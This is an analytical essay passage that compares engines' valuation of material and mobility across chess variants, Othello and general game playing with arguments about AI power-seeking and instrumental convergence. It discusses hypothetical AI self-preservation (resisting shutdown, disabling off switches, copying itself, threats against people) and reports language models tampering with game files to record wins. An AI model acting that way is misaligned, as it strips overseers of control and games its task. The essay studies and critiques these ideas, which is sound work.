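Empowerment and mobility differ over several moves. White can advance the a-pawn and then the h-pawn, or the h-pawn first. If Black's replies are the same, both orders lead to the same position, which empowerment counts only once. The opponent can also cancel a player's influence. Suppose White has two legal moves, and after either one Black's reply leads to position X or position Y with equal probability. White's choice doesn't change these odds, so White's empowerment over that period is zero, despite the two legal moves.

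A player can also influence the next position without being able to achieve a goal. A player with 32 legal moves has five bits of one-step empowerment even if every move loses. Salge and colleagues point out that an empowerment-maximising algorithm won't move towards a goal state with low empowerment. Checkmate is a low-empowerment state even for the winner, because neither player can move once the game is over, so a program that maximised only its own empowerment would avoid giving checkmate.

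Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure that does use goals. For each goal g on a list, C_g is the probability that a person would achieve g if they pursued it. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C_gᶻ

where the exponent z is at least 1. Suppose z = 2 and the list has four goals. Someone who can achieve every goal with certainty scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who would achieve each of them half the time scores log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0, the same as someone who can achieve only one goal but is certain to succeed.

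The setting includes a robot assistant whose behaviour stays fixed while the score is calculated. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high score on this measure guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. High empowerment doesn't guarantee a high score, because a person can have a lot of influence over things that don't affect any goal on the list. In simulations of random environments, the two measures were correlated, but the same state ranked highest on both only about half the time.

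Mobility is therefore close to empowerment by definition. Whether it also amounts to power depends on what the moves can achieve, which has to be tested under other rules and goals.

### AlphaZero's piece values under altered rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on each of nine variants. For each set of rules, they generated 10,000 fast games of self-play and fitted a formula that predicts the result from the difference in the number of each type of piece the two sides have. McGrath and colleagues later used a similar method to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. The table gives each piece's weight in the formula, divided by the pawn's weight.

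| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling for the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
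| Pawns may move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may move two squares from the second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawns may always move two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

These values come from game results, not from the networks' evaluations. They show which material was associated with winning under each set of rules, and therefore what a value head could learn from training on those games.

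Every piece kept a positive value, but the values changed a lot when pawns gained new moves. Values are measured in pawns, so a lower number could mean either a weaker piece or a stronger pawn. The queen's value relative to the knight hardly changed. It was worth 3.1 knights in ordinary chess, 3.2 when pawns could always move two squares and 3.3 when they could move sideways. The main change was therefore that pawns became more valuable, rising from about a third of a knight in ordinary chess to more than half when they could move sideways.

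Tomašev and colleagues connect the pawns' gain in value to their greater mobility. Pawns also gained the most value in the variant where AlphaZero used the new moves most. Sideways pawn moves made up 11.4 per cent of all moves in that variant. The extra double steps made up 2.4 per cent when pawns could always make them and 1.2 per cent when they could do so only from the second or third rank.

However, a pawn can also turn into a queen. In 28.7 per cent of the games where pawns could always move two squares, a pawn promoted with a double step, so faster promotion may explain much of the pawn's gain. Taking mobility away from pawns didn't have the opposite effect. When they could move only one square, the queen's value rose slightly, but the knight, bishop and rook lost value. This rule takes only one possible double step from each pawn, though, so it may be too small a change to have a clear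 effect.

The stalemate variant keeps the same moves but changes the goal, so that stalemating the opponent wins. In the king-and-pawn endgame used earlier to explain zugzwang, White to move could only draw, because protecting the pawn left Black with no legal moves. In this variant, White would win. Slater's argument that mobility decides the game, because the loser has no legal moves left, would be much more accurate here. The rook's value fell from 5.63 to 4.76, but it also fell to 5.02 in the no-castling variant, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the new goal.

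When players could capture their own pieces, AlphaZero did so in 52.5 per cent of games, usually to remove a pawn. Tomašev and colleagues explain that these captures can open lines for an attack or help a king escape. Emptying a square can therefore be worth more to a player than keeping the pawn on it, even though an extra pawn usually helps to win.

All nine variants still reward checkmate, so they are better evidence about changes in the rules than about changes in the goal.

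### Losing chess and Othello

In losing chess, players try to get rid of all their pieces. Captures are compulsory, and the opponent can capture the king like any other piece. An extra queen is usually a disadvantage because its owner has to lose it to win.

Restricting the opponent is still useful in losing chess. Suppose White opens by moving the queen's pawn two squares and Black replies by moving the king's pawn two squares. In ordinary chess, White would have 29 legal moves, and Black's reply would be a dubious gambit. In losing chess, White has to take the pawn because that is the only capture available, so White's one-step empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits instead of log₂ 29 ≈ 4.86 bits. Black has given up a pawn, which is an advantage under these rules, and can choose freely on the next turn because Black has no captures to make.

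A player's own mobility is harder to classify. In ordinary chess, a piece that can reach more squares nearly always gives its owner more choice, but in losing chess, where captures are compulsory, it can leave the owner with none. A bishop with long open diagonals, for example, can be forced to take pieces that the opponent puts in its path. We should therefore expect the number of squares a piece attacks to be less valuable in losing chess, or even to count against its owner, while freedom to choose among moves stays useful. This follows from the rules and isn't a finding from the play of trained engines.

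The Chess Variant Pages describe a program that can play losing chess, losing checkers and several ordinary chess-like games. The program has separate weights for material, the mobility of each piece and total mobility. Users can set these weights for each game, so having more pieces doesn't have to count as an advantage.

Othello separates material from mobility in another way. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins. The number of discs therefore has final value in Othello, unlike material in chess.

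Even so, holding few discs is often good in the middle game of Othello. The opponent then has few lines of discs to trap, and so few legal moves. An opponent who runs out of safe moves may have to play next to a corner and let the player take it. Nobody can turn over a disc in a corner, so the player can safely use it to win others later. According to *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, mobility is the most important feature in Othello evaluation functions, while chess functions typically combine material, mobility, control of the centre, king safety and pawn structure.

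The player with more discs at the end of an Othello game wins, but a program that took as many discs as possible on each turn would often lose because of it. Taking fewer discs is good advice for only part of the game, because the player must finish with more than the opponent and loses if left with none.

### Programs for unfamiliar games

Some programs receive a game's rules only shortly before playing it. Their programmers can't specify in advance what a queen or a corner is worth, so the programs need features that make sense in many games.

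*Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2011) describes a program that builds an evaluation function from a game's rules. The program treats mobility, the payoff to each player and how soon the game will end as the most important aspects of any game. It finished first or second in three annual competitions.

Pell's *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes a program that invents new games, choosing the board size, the types of movement and the complexity of the pieces at random. This is a practical counterpart to averaging over goals, although it mostly varies the rules within one family of games. Pell also wrote METAGAMER, which analyses the rules of such a game and estimates what the pieces are worth without playing it first. In one set of results, Pell gave METAGAMER only mobility terms, one of which counts the squares a piece could eventually reach,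 giving less weight to those that take more moves.

Designers of chess variants have used similar estimates. The Chess Variant Pages' *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility* adjusts the usual count of moves on an empty board to allow for pieces that get in the way. If each square is empty with probability p, a rook always attacks or defends the first square in its path, the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. With p = 0.68275, a rook attacks or defends 7.88 squares on average, a bishop 5.81 and a knight 5.25. If the knight is set at 3 points, the bishop is worth 3.3, the rook 4.5 and the queen 7.8. However, p was chosen to give roughly the accepted values, and the page warns against treating the method as exact.

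Restricting the opponent can make a win easier to prove, in chess or in other games. To prove a win, a program needs only one good move on its own turn, but it needs an answer to every reply its opponent could make. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes how a program can use the number of the opponent's legal moves as a first estimate of how much it still has to prove, so a position with 30 replies starts at 30. This works for losing chess as well as for ordinary chess. The estimate is of the work a proof would take, not the chance of winning.

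Clune and Pell both decided in advance that mobility was worth measuring. Their work is evidence that experienced programmers found it useful across games, but doesn't show how often mobility helps or whether it can do harm. In *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021), Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues tested this in 695 games by giving each program one feature as its whole evaluation function. For every feature, one program tried to increase it and another to reduce it. The programs looked two moves ahead and played against programs that used other features.

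| Feature | Win rate when seeking more (%) | Games where this was the sole best | Win rate when seeking less (%) | Games where this was the sole best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pieces | 62.1 | 181 | 39.9 | 12 |
| Legal moves | 57.8 | 65 | 43.6 | 13 |
| Legal moves with different destinations | 57.6 | 53 | 44.7 | 6 |
| Pieces near the centre | 54.5 | 37 | 44.6 | 13 |

A program that scored every position as zero won 48.5 per cent of its games. On average, therefore, programs that sought more pieces, more legal moves or more central pieces did better than one with no preference, and programs that sought fewer did worse. This is the broadest evidence that material and mobility are useful across many sets of rules. It also shows that whether more is better depends on the game, since trying to have fewer pieces was the best strategy in 12 games and trying to have fewer legal moves was the best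 in 13.

Some of these exceptions may be due to chance, because Stephenson and colleagues compared many strategies and may have played as few as ten games against each combination of opponents. A program that looks only two moves ahead may also depend on a simple feature in a way that a stronger program would not. The games also aren't a random sample of possible goals, because people invented them to be interesting to play and many share a history.

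Stephenson and colleagues then tried to predict the best feature for each game from the terms in its rules. A program that sought more pieces in every game won 62.1 per cent of the time. One that chose a feature using their best prediction method would have won 71.0 per cent, and one that always chose the best feature would have won 78.7 per cent. Material is thus a good default, but a program can do much better if it values different things in different games.

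### A Stockfish that advanced its king

A program can also pursue a different goal under the same rules. A programmer once modified Stockfish to reward every step its king took up the board. The programmer wanted to produce fake games in which an early king march, normally a terrible plan, appeared to work well.

The programmer later reported that the engine pushed its king forward immediately when it searched only a few moves ahead. When it searched further, it mostly attacked the other player first, which made the king's route safer, and advanced the king late in the game. The programmer believed that the evaluation function now counted only the king's progress and checkmate. The engine became careless with most of its pieces, but it still guarded its queen.

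This looks like an informal case of instrumental convergence, because the engine had a new goal but used some of the same means as an ordinary chess player. If the programmer was right that the evaluation function stored no value for a queen, the engine must have protected its queen because its search worked out anew in each position that losing it led to worse scores. The engine might have neglected its other pieces because their usefulness appeared only after more moves than it could examine.

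But the modified engine kept Stockfish's score for checkmate, which outweighed everything else, so it still had the ordinary goal of chess alongside the new one. It could have attacked and kept its queen in order to give checkmate, whatever happened to its king. The evidence is also limited to one person's recollections and a sample game, with no count of how often the engine behaved this way.

Removing the checkmate score would make a better test. The engine would still have a reason to avoid being checkmated, and to delay giving checkmate, because either would end the game before its king reached the last rank. If it protected its queen and wore down the opponent's forces but delayed an available checkmate, the queen would clearly be useful for the king's march itself. Researchers could repeat the experiment with other goals, such as placing a knight in a corner or keeping all the pawns,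 and count how often each version gave up its queen.

### Which values change sign

Having more material usually helps in ordinary chess and in every variant that Tomašev and colleagues tested, but it hurts in losing chess and often in the middle of an Othello game. Stephenson and colleagues' results suggest that such reversals are uncommon among the games people play. Space has had no comparable test. The nearest substitute, keeping pieces near the centre, helped less on average than material or mobility and was sometimes harmful.

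The value of having more legal moves is more stable, for a reason that doesn't depend on the goal. An extra legal move can't worsen a perfect player's result if they already have another, because they can ignore it. If the two players want opposite results, the extra move can't help the opponent either. This is true in chess, losing chess and Othello, as long as the other moves stay legal and nothing else in the position changes. But a player with no other legal move has to play the extra one. In chess, this can turn a drawn stalemate into a loss, as in the endgame with two knights, and in Othello it replaces a pass with a forced move.

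An extra piece can add moves, but it also occupies a square and gives the opponent something to capture. In losing chess, where captures are compulsory, it may create a capture that rules out every other move.

Positions that differ in their number of legal moves usually differ in other ways too. The pieces stand on different squares, so the 20 moves available in one position may be better than the 30 in another. This is why seeking fewer legal moves can be the best simple strategy in some games, even though an extra choice can't hurt a perfect player who already has a legal move. A network that learned to score mobility highly in chess would have learned something that often holds in other games, but from positions where the pieces' reach, the number of legal moves and the player's prospects usually rise together.

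## How far the comparison with power-seeking reaches

Slater suggested that mobility matters in contests from draughts to war. Tests on hundreds of board games have given this some support, but war has no list of legal moves, and the two sides may not even agree on who has won. Anyone who compares chess engines with power-seeking AI has to make a similar jump. The comparison is an argument by analogy, with five steps:

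1. Control, in the form of material, mobility or space, helps to win the game.
2. Training on results alone teaches an engine to value that control.
3. Training on open-ended tasks, such as running a business or doing research, would also reward control, in this case over money, computing power or information.
4. Systems trained on such tasks would come to value it.
5. What they valued would include control over people and over their own operation, such as whether anyone could switch them off.

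### Control on the board

The analogy requires only that control helps in most games. Tests on board games suggest that it does, so this step is fairly secure. Some doubt remains because mobility may only be a sign of being ahead, as Turing objected, and because the rules can reverse the value of material, as in losing chess.

The evidence that training teaches engines to value control is more mixed. It is fairly good for material but mostly correlational for mobility and space. This complicates the analogy with power-seeking, because a rook is useful only in chess. Having more choices is useful for far more goals, but there is less evidence that the networks value it.

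### Whether open-ended tasks reward control

Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have proposed lists of means that would help with almost any goal, including survival, resources and keeping one's present goals. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and looks for choices that rationality would still favour. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards having more choices later, which is the closest of the three to mobility. Gallow finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the fear that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe.

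A bias towards having choices may not favour control over people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of "lotteries" the agent could bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Tarsney then gives the agent random goals, assuming only that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Such an agent is more likely to choose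 the situation with more power. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the situation with the larger set.

Chess has simple cases of this. A player with a king and queen against a lone king can nearly always force a win, let the game end in a draw, or resign and lose. The opponent can choose to lose but can't force anything better. Whatever result a player wanted, playing the side with the queen would be at least as good as playing the other side.

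Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and so uninteresting. Tarsney answers that the result also helps us judge what sacrifices and risks are worth accepting to gain power. Suppose an agent values its present situation at 0.6 and a more powerful one at 0.8, and trying to reach the second has probability p of leading to an outcome worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.8(1 − p) > 0.6, so the agent should accept any risk below 25 per cent.

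In real choices, one option rarely offers everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If a perfect outcome is worth 1 and a worthless one 0, an agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless can expect 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless can expect 1/3 and 1/2, so it prefers the second.

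Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may have limited use for prediction. The exception is when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be attractive under almost any goal. The claim is much less predictive in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky.

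Chess also makes power look more competitive than it has to be. The players want opposite results, so any power one gains to force a result is power the other loses to prevent it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza without taking it from the others. AlphaZero's training rewards restricting the opponent in every game, but a system that runs a business may do worse if its suppliers and customers have fewer choices.

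*Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, gives a reason not to be too reassured by this. For a system to choose cooperation, cooperating has to be better than every alternative, not just better than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't buy it if someone else sold one for $400. Similarly, trading with people might be the worse option for a system that could take what it needed. The same test applies to control. Even if control would help with a task, the best way to do the task may not involve acquiring it, though the article describes acquisition as likely for something as general as resources.

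Developers can also train a system on more than the result. If the system is meant for open-ended tasks, they could penalise it for acquiring money or access it didn't need. This would weaken the analogy, provided they noticed when it did so.

### Whether trained systems would value it

Even if control helps with most tasks, a system trained on them might not pursue it. Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that certain means would help with many goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

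Go engines are a simpler example of how a resource can help a system without the system pursuing it. More computing power for search helped KataGo against its adversary, but KataGo doesn't pursue computing power, because none of its moves could obtain any.

Thorstad also questions what follows from theorems about most goals, such as the one Turner and colleagues use to argue that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling these values among the states would lead the agent to avoid shutdown, but it acts on its actual values, which favor shutdown. The theorem is a reason for concern only if training could easily have produced one of the shuffled versions. Thorstad makes the same point about a person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. There may be many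 more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided wanting to harm her.

A defender could reply that developers don't know how close training comes to producing the wrong values. Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, without claiming that real systems will have random goals.

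Turner has become more cautious about the original theorem, which concerns agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the theory to other ways of making decisions. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. Turner also argues that predicting that an AI system will choose dangerous plans requires assumptions about how it generates and selects plans, as well as facts about which plans would succeed.

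AlphaZero's network falls well short of perfect play, but it still learned to value material. Training can therefore teach an imperfect system to value a resource, at least when that resource helps in millions of similar games. Open-ended tasks resemble each other less, so a system might learn narrower lessons from them.

A system might also seek control without any stored judgement that control is useful. Arbital gives the example of airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to travel and don't need a separate drive to buy them. Similarly, a chess program that always chooses the move most likely to lead to checkmate will usually protect its pawns, but will give one up whenever this improves its chances. Arbital acknowledges that some kinds of training might produce separate drives, as natural selection gave people curiosity instead of leaving them to calculate when information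 would be useful.

AlphaZero plans through its search and stores preferences in its network. The difference matters because a good planner stops seeking control when control no longer helps, but a stored preference may persist. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. When researchers gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles, in which the policy head rejected winning moves, most of which gave up material.

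Thorstad thinks that such mistakes become less likely as systems become more capable and experience more environments. The language model GPT-4o, for example, readily explained why collecting keys without opening chests would be a mistake. But a model's answer is limited evidence of what it would do, since Leela's puzzles suggest that a network can contain the right judgement and still act on the wrong one.

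### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known version of the argument, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), begins with a chess-playing robot that is very different from AlphaZero and seems harmless. Omohundro uses it to argue that an AI system doesn't need a hostile goal to be dangerous. Without special precautions, he argues, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

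Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get money for chess books and tutors, and computing power to improve its play. It would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid robbery or murder. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarizes the argument for self-protection by saying that a chess player that has been turned off plays no chess.

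This robot has a goal that extends over many games. If it expected to win ten games a day for 1,000 days, being unplugged after the first day would mean 9,990 fewer wins. AlphaZero's value head predicts only the result of the current game. It learns from games that reached a result under the rules, so none of its training examples show a person causing a loss by switching off the computer.

AlphaZero also cannot detect the threat of being switched off. A network could in principle learn to detect almost anything that its input contains evidence of, but AlphaZero's input contains only information about the game, and none about the computer, its power supply or the people who run it.

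### Why a chess planner stays on the board

A blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space that people gave it. More computing power would therefore not lead the program to look for ways to win outside the game. For existing chess engines this is right, because of how their search works. In simplified form, an engine chooses the move

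a* = argmax Q(s, a), with a in A(s)

Here A(s) is the set of legal moves in position s, and Q(s, a) is the search's estimate of how good move a is. At the start of a chess game, A(s) contains 20 moves. The search can rank them in any order, but it can't return anything else, such as copying the program to another computer. AlphaZero selects moves by how often the search visited them instead of directly by Q, but it chooses from the same set.

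The search can't include actions outside the game at any depth. It finds each later position by applying the rules of chess to an earlier one, so every position in the tree is a chess position. No branch includes someone unplugging the computer or the opponent falling ill. A faster computer would examine more positions, and a perfect value head would score them correctly, but neither would add anything outside chess to the tree.

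Whatever AlphaZero's network learned about rooks depends on activations that represent squares and pieces. Without further training, those activations don't represent money or computers, so the network's preference for rooks can't become a preference for money or computers.

Gram Stone, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that we should still expect instrumental convergence within chess. If one chess subplan were useful in many other subplans, a program that plans ahead would often carry it out. In this view, engines differ from dangerous AI systems mainly because they plan in terms of chess rather than the natural world.

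Something outside the game could also affect an engine through training, without any planning. If an opponent's program crashed and forfeited whenever White castled on move 12, an engine trained against it would learn to castle on move 12. The engine would be exploiting a software fault without representing software or looking for faults. AlphaZero had little opportunity to learn such exploits, because it trained against itself and the program applied the rules exactly.

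### When the actions include more than moves

Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes that a program whose strategies included actions outside chess could find the ones Omohundro describes. If we taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, the post says, we shouldn't be surprised if it killed its opponent. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the post is about programs that choose chess moves, while Omohundro's argument is about systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, goes further, arguing that such a system would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. It could do this only if it could represent the barrier and had actions that affected it.

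In 2025, Palisade Research tested language models that were playing chess but could also act on the game's files, and some tried to win that way. A planner with more available actions can choose differently even if its goal stays the same. Suppose a program expects its best chess move to win 5 per cent of the time, and an action outside the game to produce a recorded win 90 per cent of the time. If its goal is a recorded win, the rule that previously selected the best chess move now selects the outside action.

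If its goal were to win by legal moves, the outside action would be worth nothing. Omohundro's talk similarly distinguishes a robot whose goal is to win games from one whose goal is to increase an internal count of its wins. The second robot could raise the count without playing. This difference hardly matters in AlphaZero's training, because the network can affect the recorded result only by choosing moves.

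According to Arbital, an AI system would probably need to understand its own situation, among other things, to seek resources in this way. A program that didn't know it ran on a computer wouldn't see why computing power would help it. In 2016, Arbital described the machine learning of the time as well short of this understanding. That is now out of date, since language models can describe themselves as programs that run on computers. Arbital also says that a system could come to seek resources without such understanding. If programmers gave a system more computing power whenever it behaved in a certain way, and its results then improved, training could reinforce that behaviour.

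The restriction to legal moves is also a safeguard that open-ended tasks lack. The rules of chess define every permitted move, so a programmer can block all others, but nobody can list in advance every acceptable action for a system that writes software or sends messages.

### Off switches and people

Tarsney gives a general version of Omohundro's argument for self-protection. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If it survived, it could probably bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. Tarsney admits that this is slightly idealised. In chess, for example, a player in zugzwang would like to do nothing but has to move. *The shutdown problem* applies the argument to software agents, which might disable their off switches, copy themselves to new servers, or make promises or threats.

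The robot's resistance to valuing checkers is more controversial. Gallow finds that rationality favours preserving one's desires, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies this. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Once the robot had stopped caring about chess, playing less chess would no longer be a failure by its own standards. A defender of Gallow's view could reply that the robot would decide beforehand, while it still cared about chess and could foresee the lost games.

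Avoiding shutdown also differs from controlling people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this. Omohundro suggests a possible link between avoiding shutdown and controlling people. If a roboticist kept trying to unplug a robot, the robot would have a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. This depends on how much the robot's goal outweighs everything else it values.

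Thorstad also doubts that counting options can show that a system would resist shutdown. In his example, designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland had enough states, Turner and colleagues' theorem would imply that most goals favour going there, so designers could use it in place of an off switch. Thorstad expects that an intelligent system would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and ignore their number. But then the number of states open to a system that stays switched on wouldn't be a good reason for it to resist shutdown either.

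One answer is that resources matter because they make a system more effective, not because they lead to more states. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can expand what an agent can do in every direction, though this too is highly idealised. The agent would then want these resources for almost any goal, however many states Dreamland had.

How much control an agent seeks also matters. The case for fearing catastrophe depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some means to their goals so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer would try to rule the world. Thorstad finds that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

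AlphaGo often gave away territory when it was winning, so it is a small example of a system that didn't keep accumulating control. Arbital warns that a goal which sounds limited may still reward more control. For example, a system that maximised the chance of a button staying pressed might use the energy of another star to raise that chance from 0.999 to 0.9999. Once a Go game ends and the rules settle who has won, more territory can't make the win more certain, but many open-ended tasks have no point at which success is settled.
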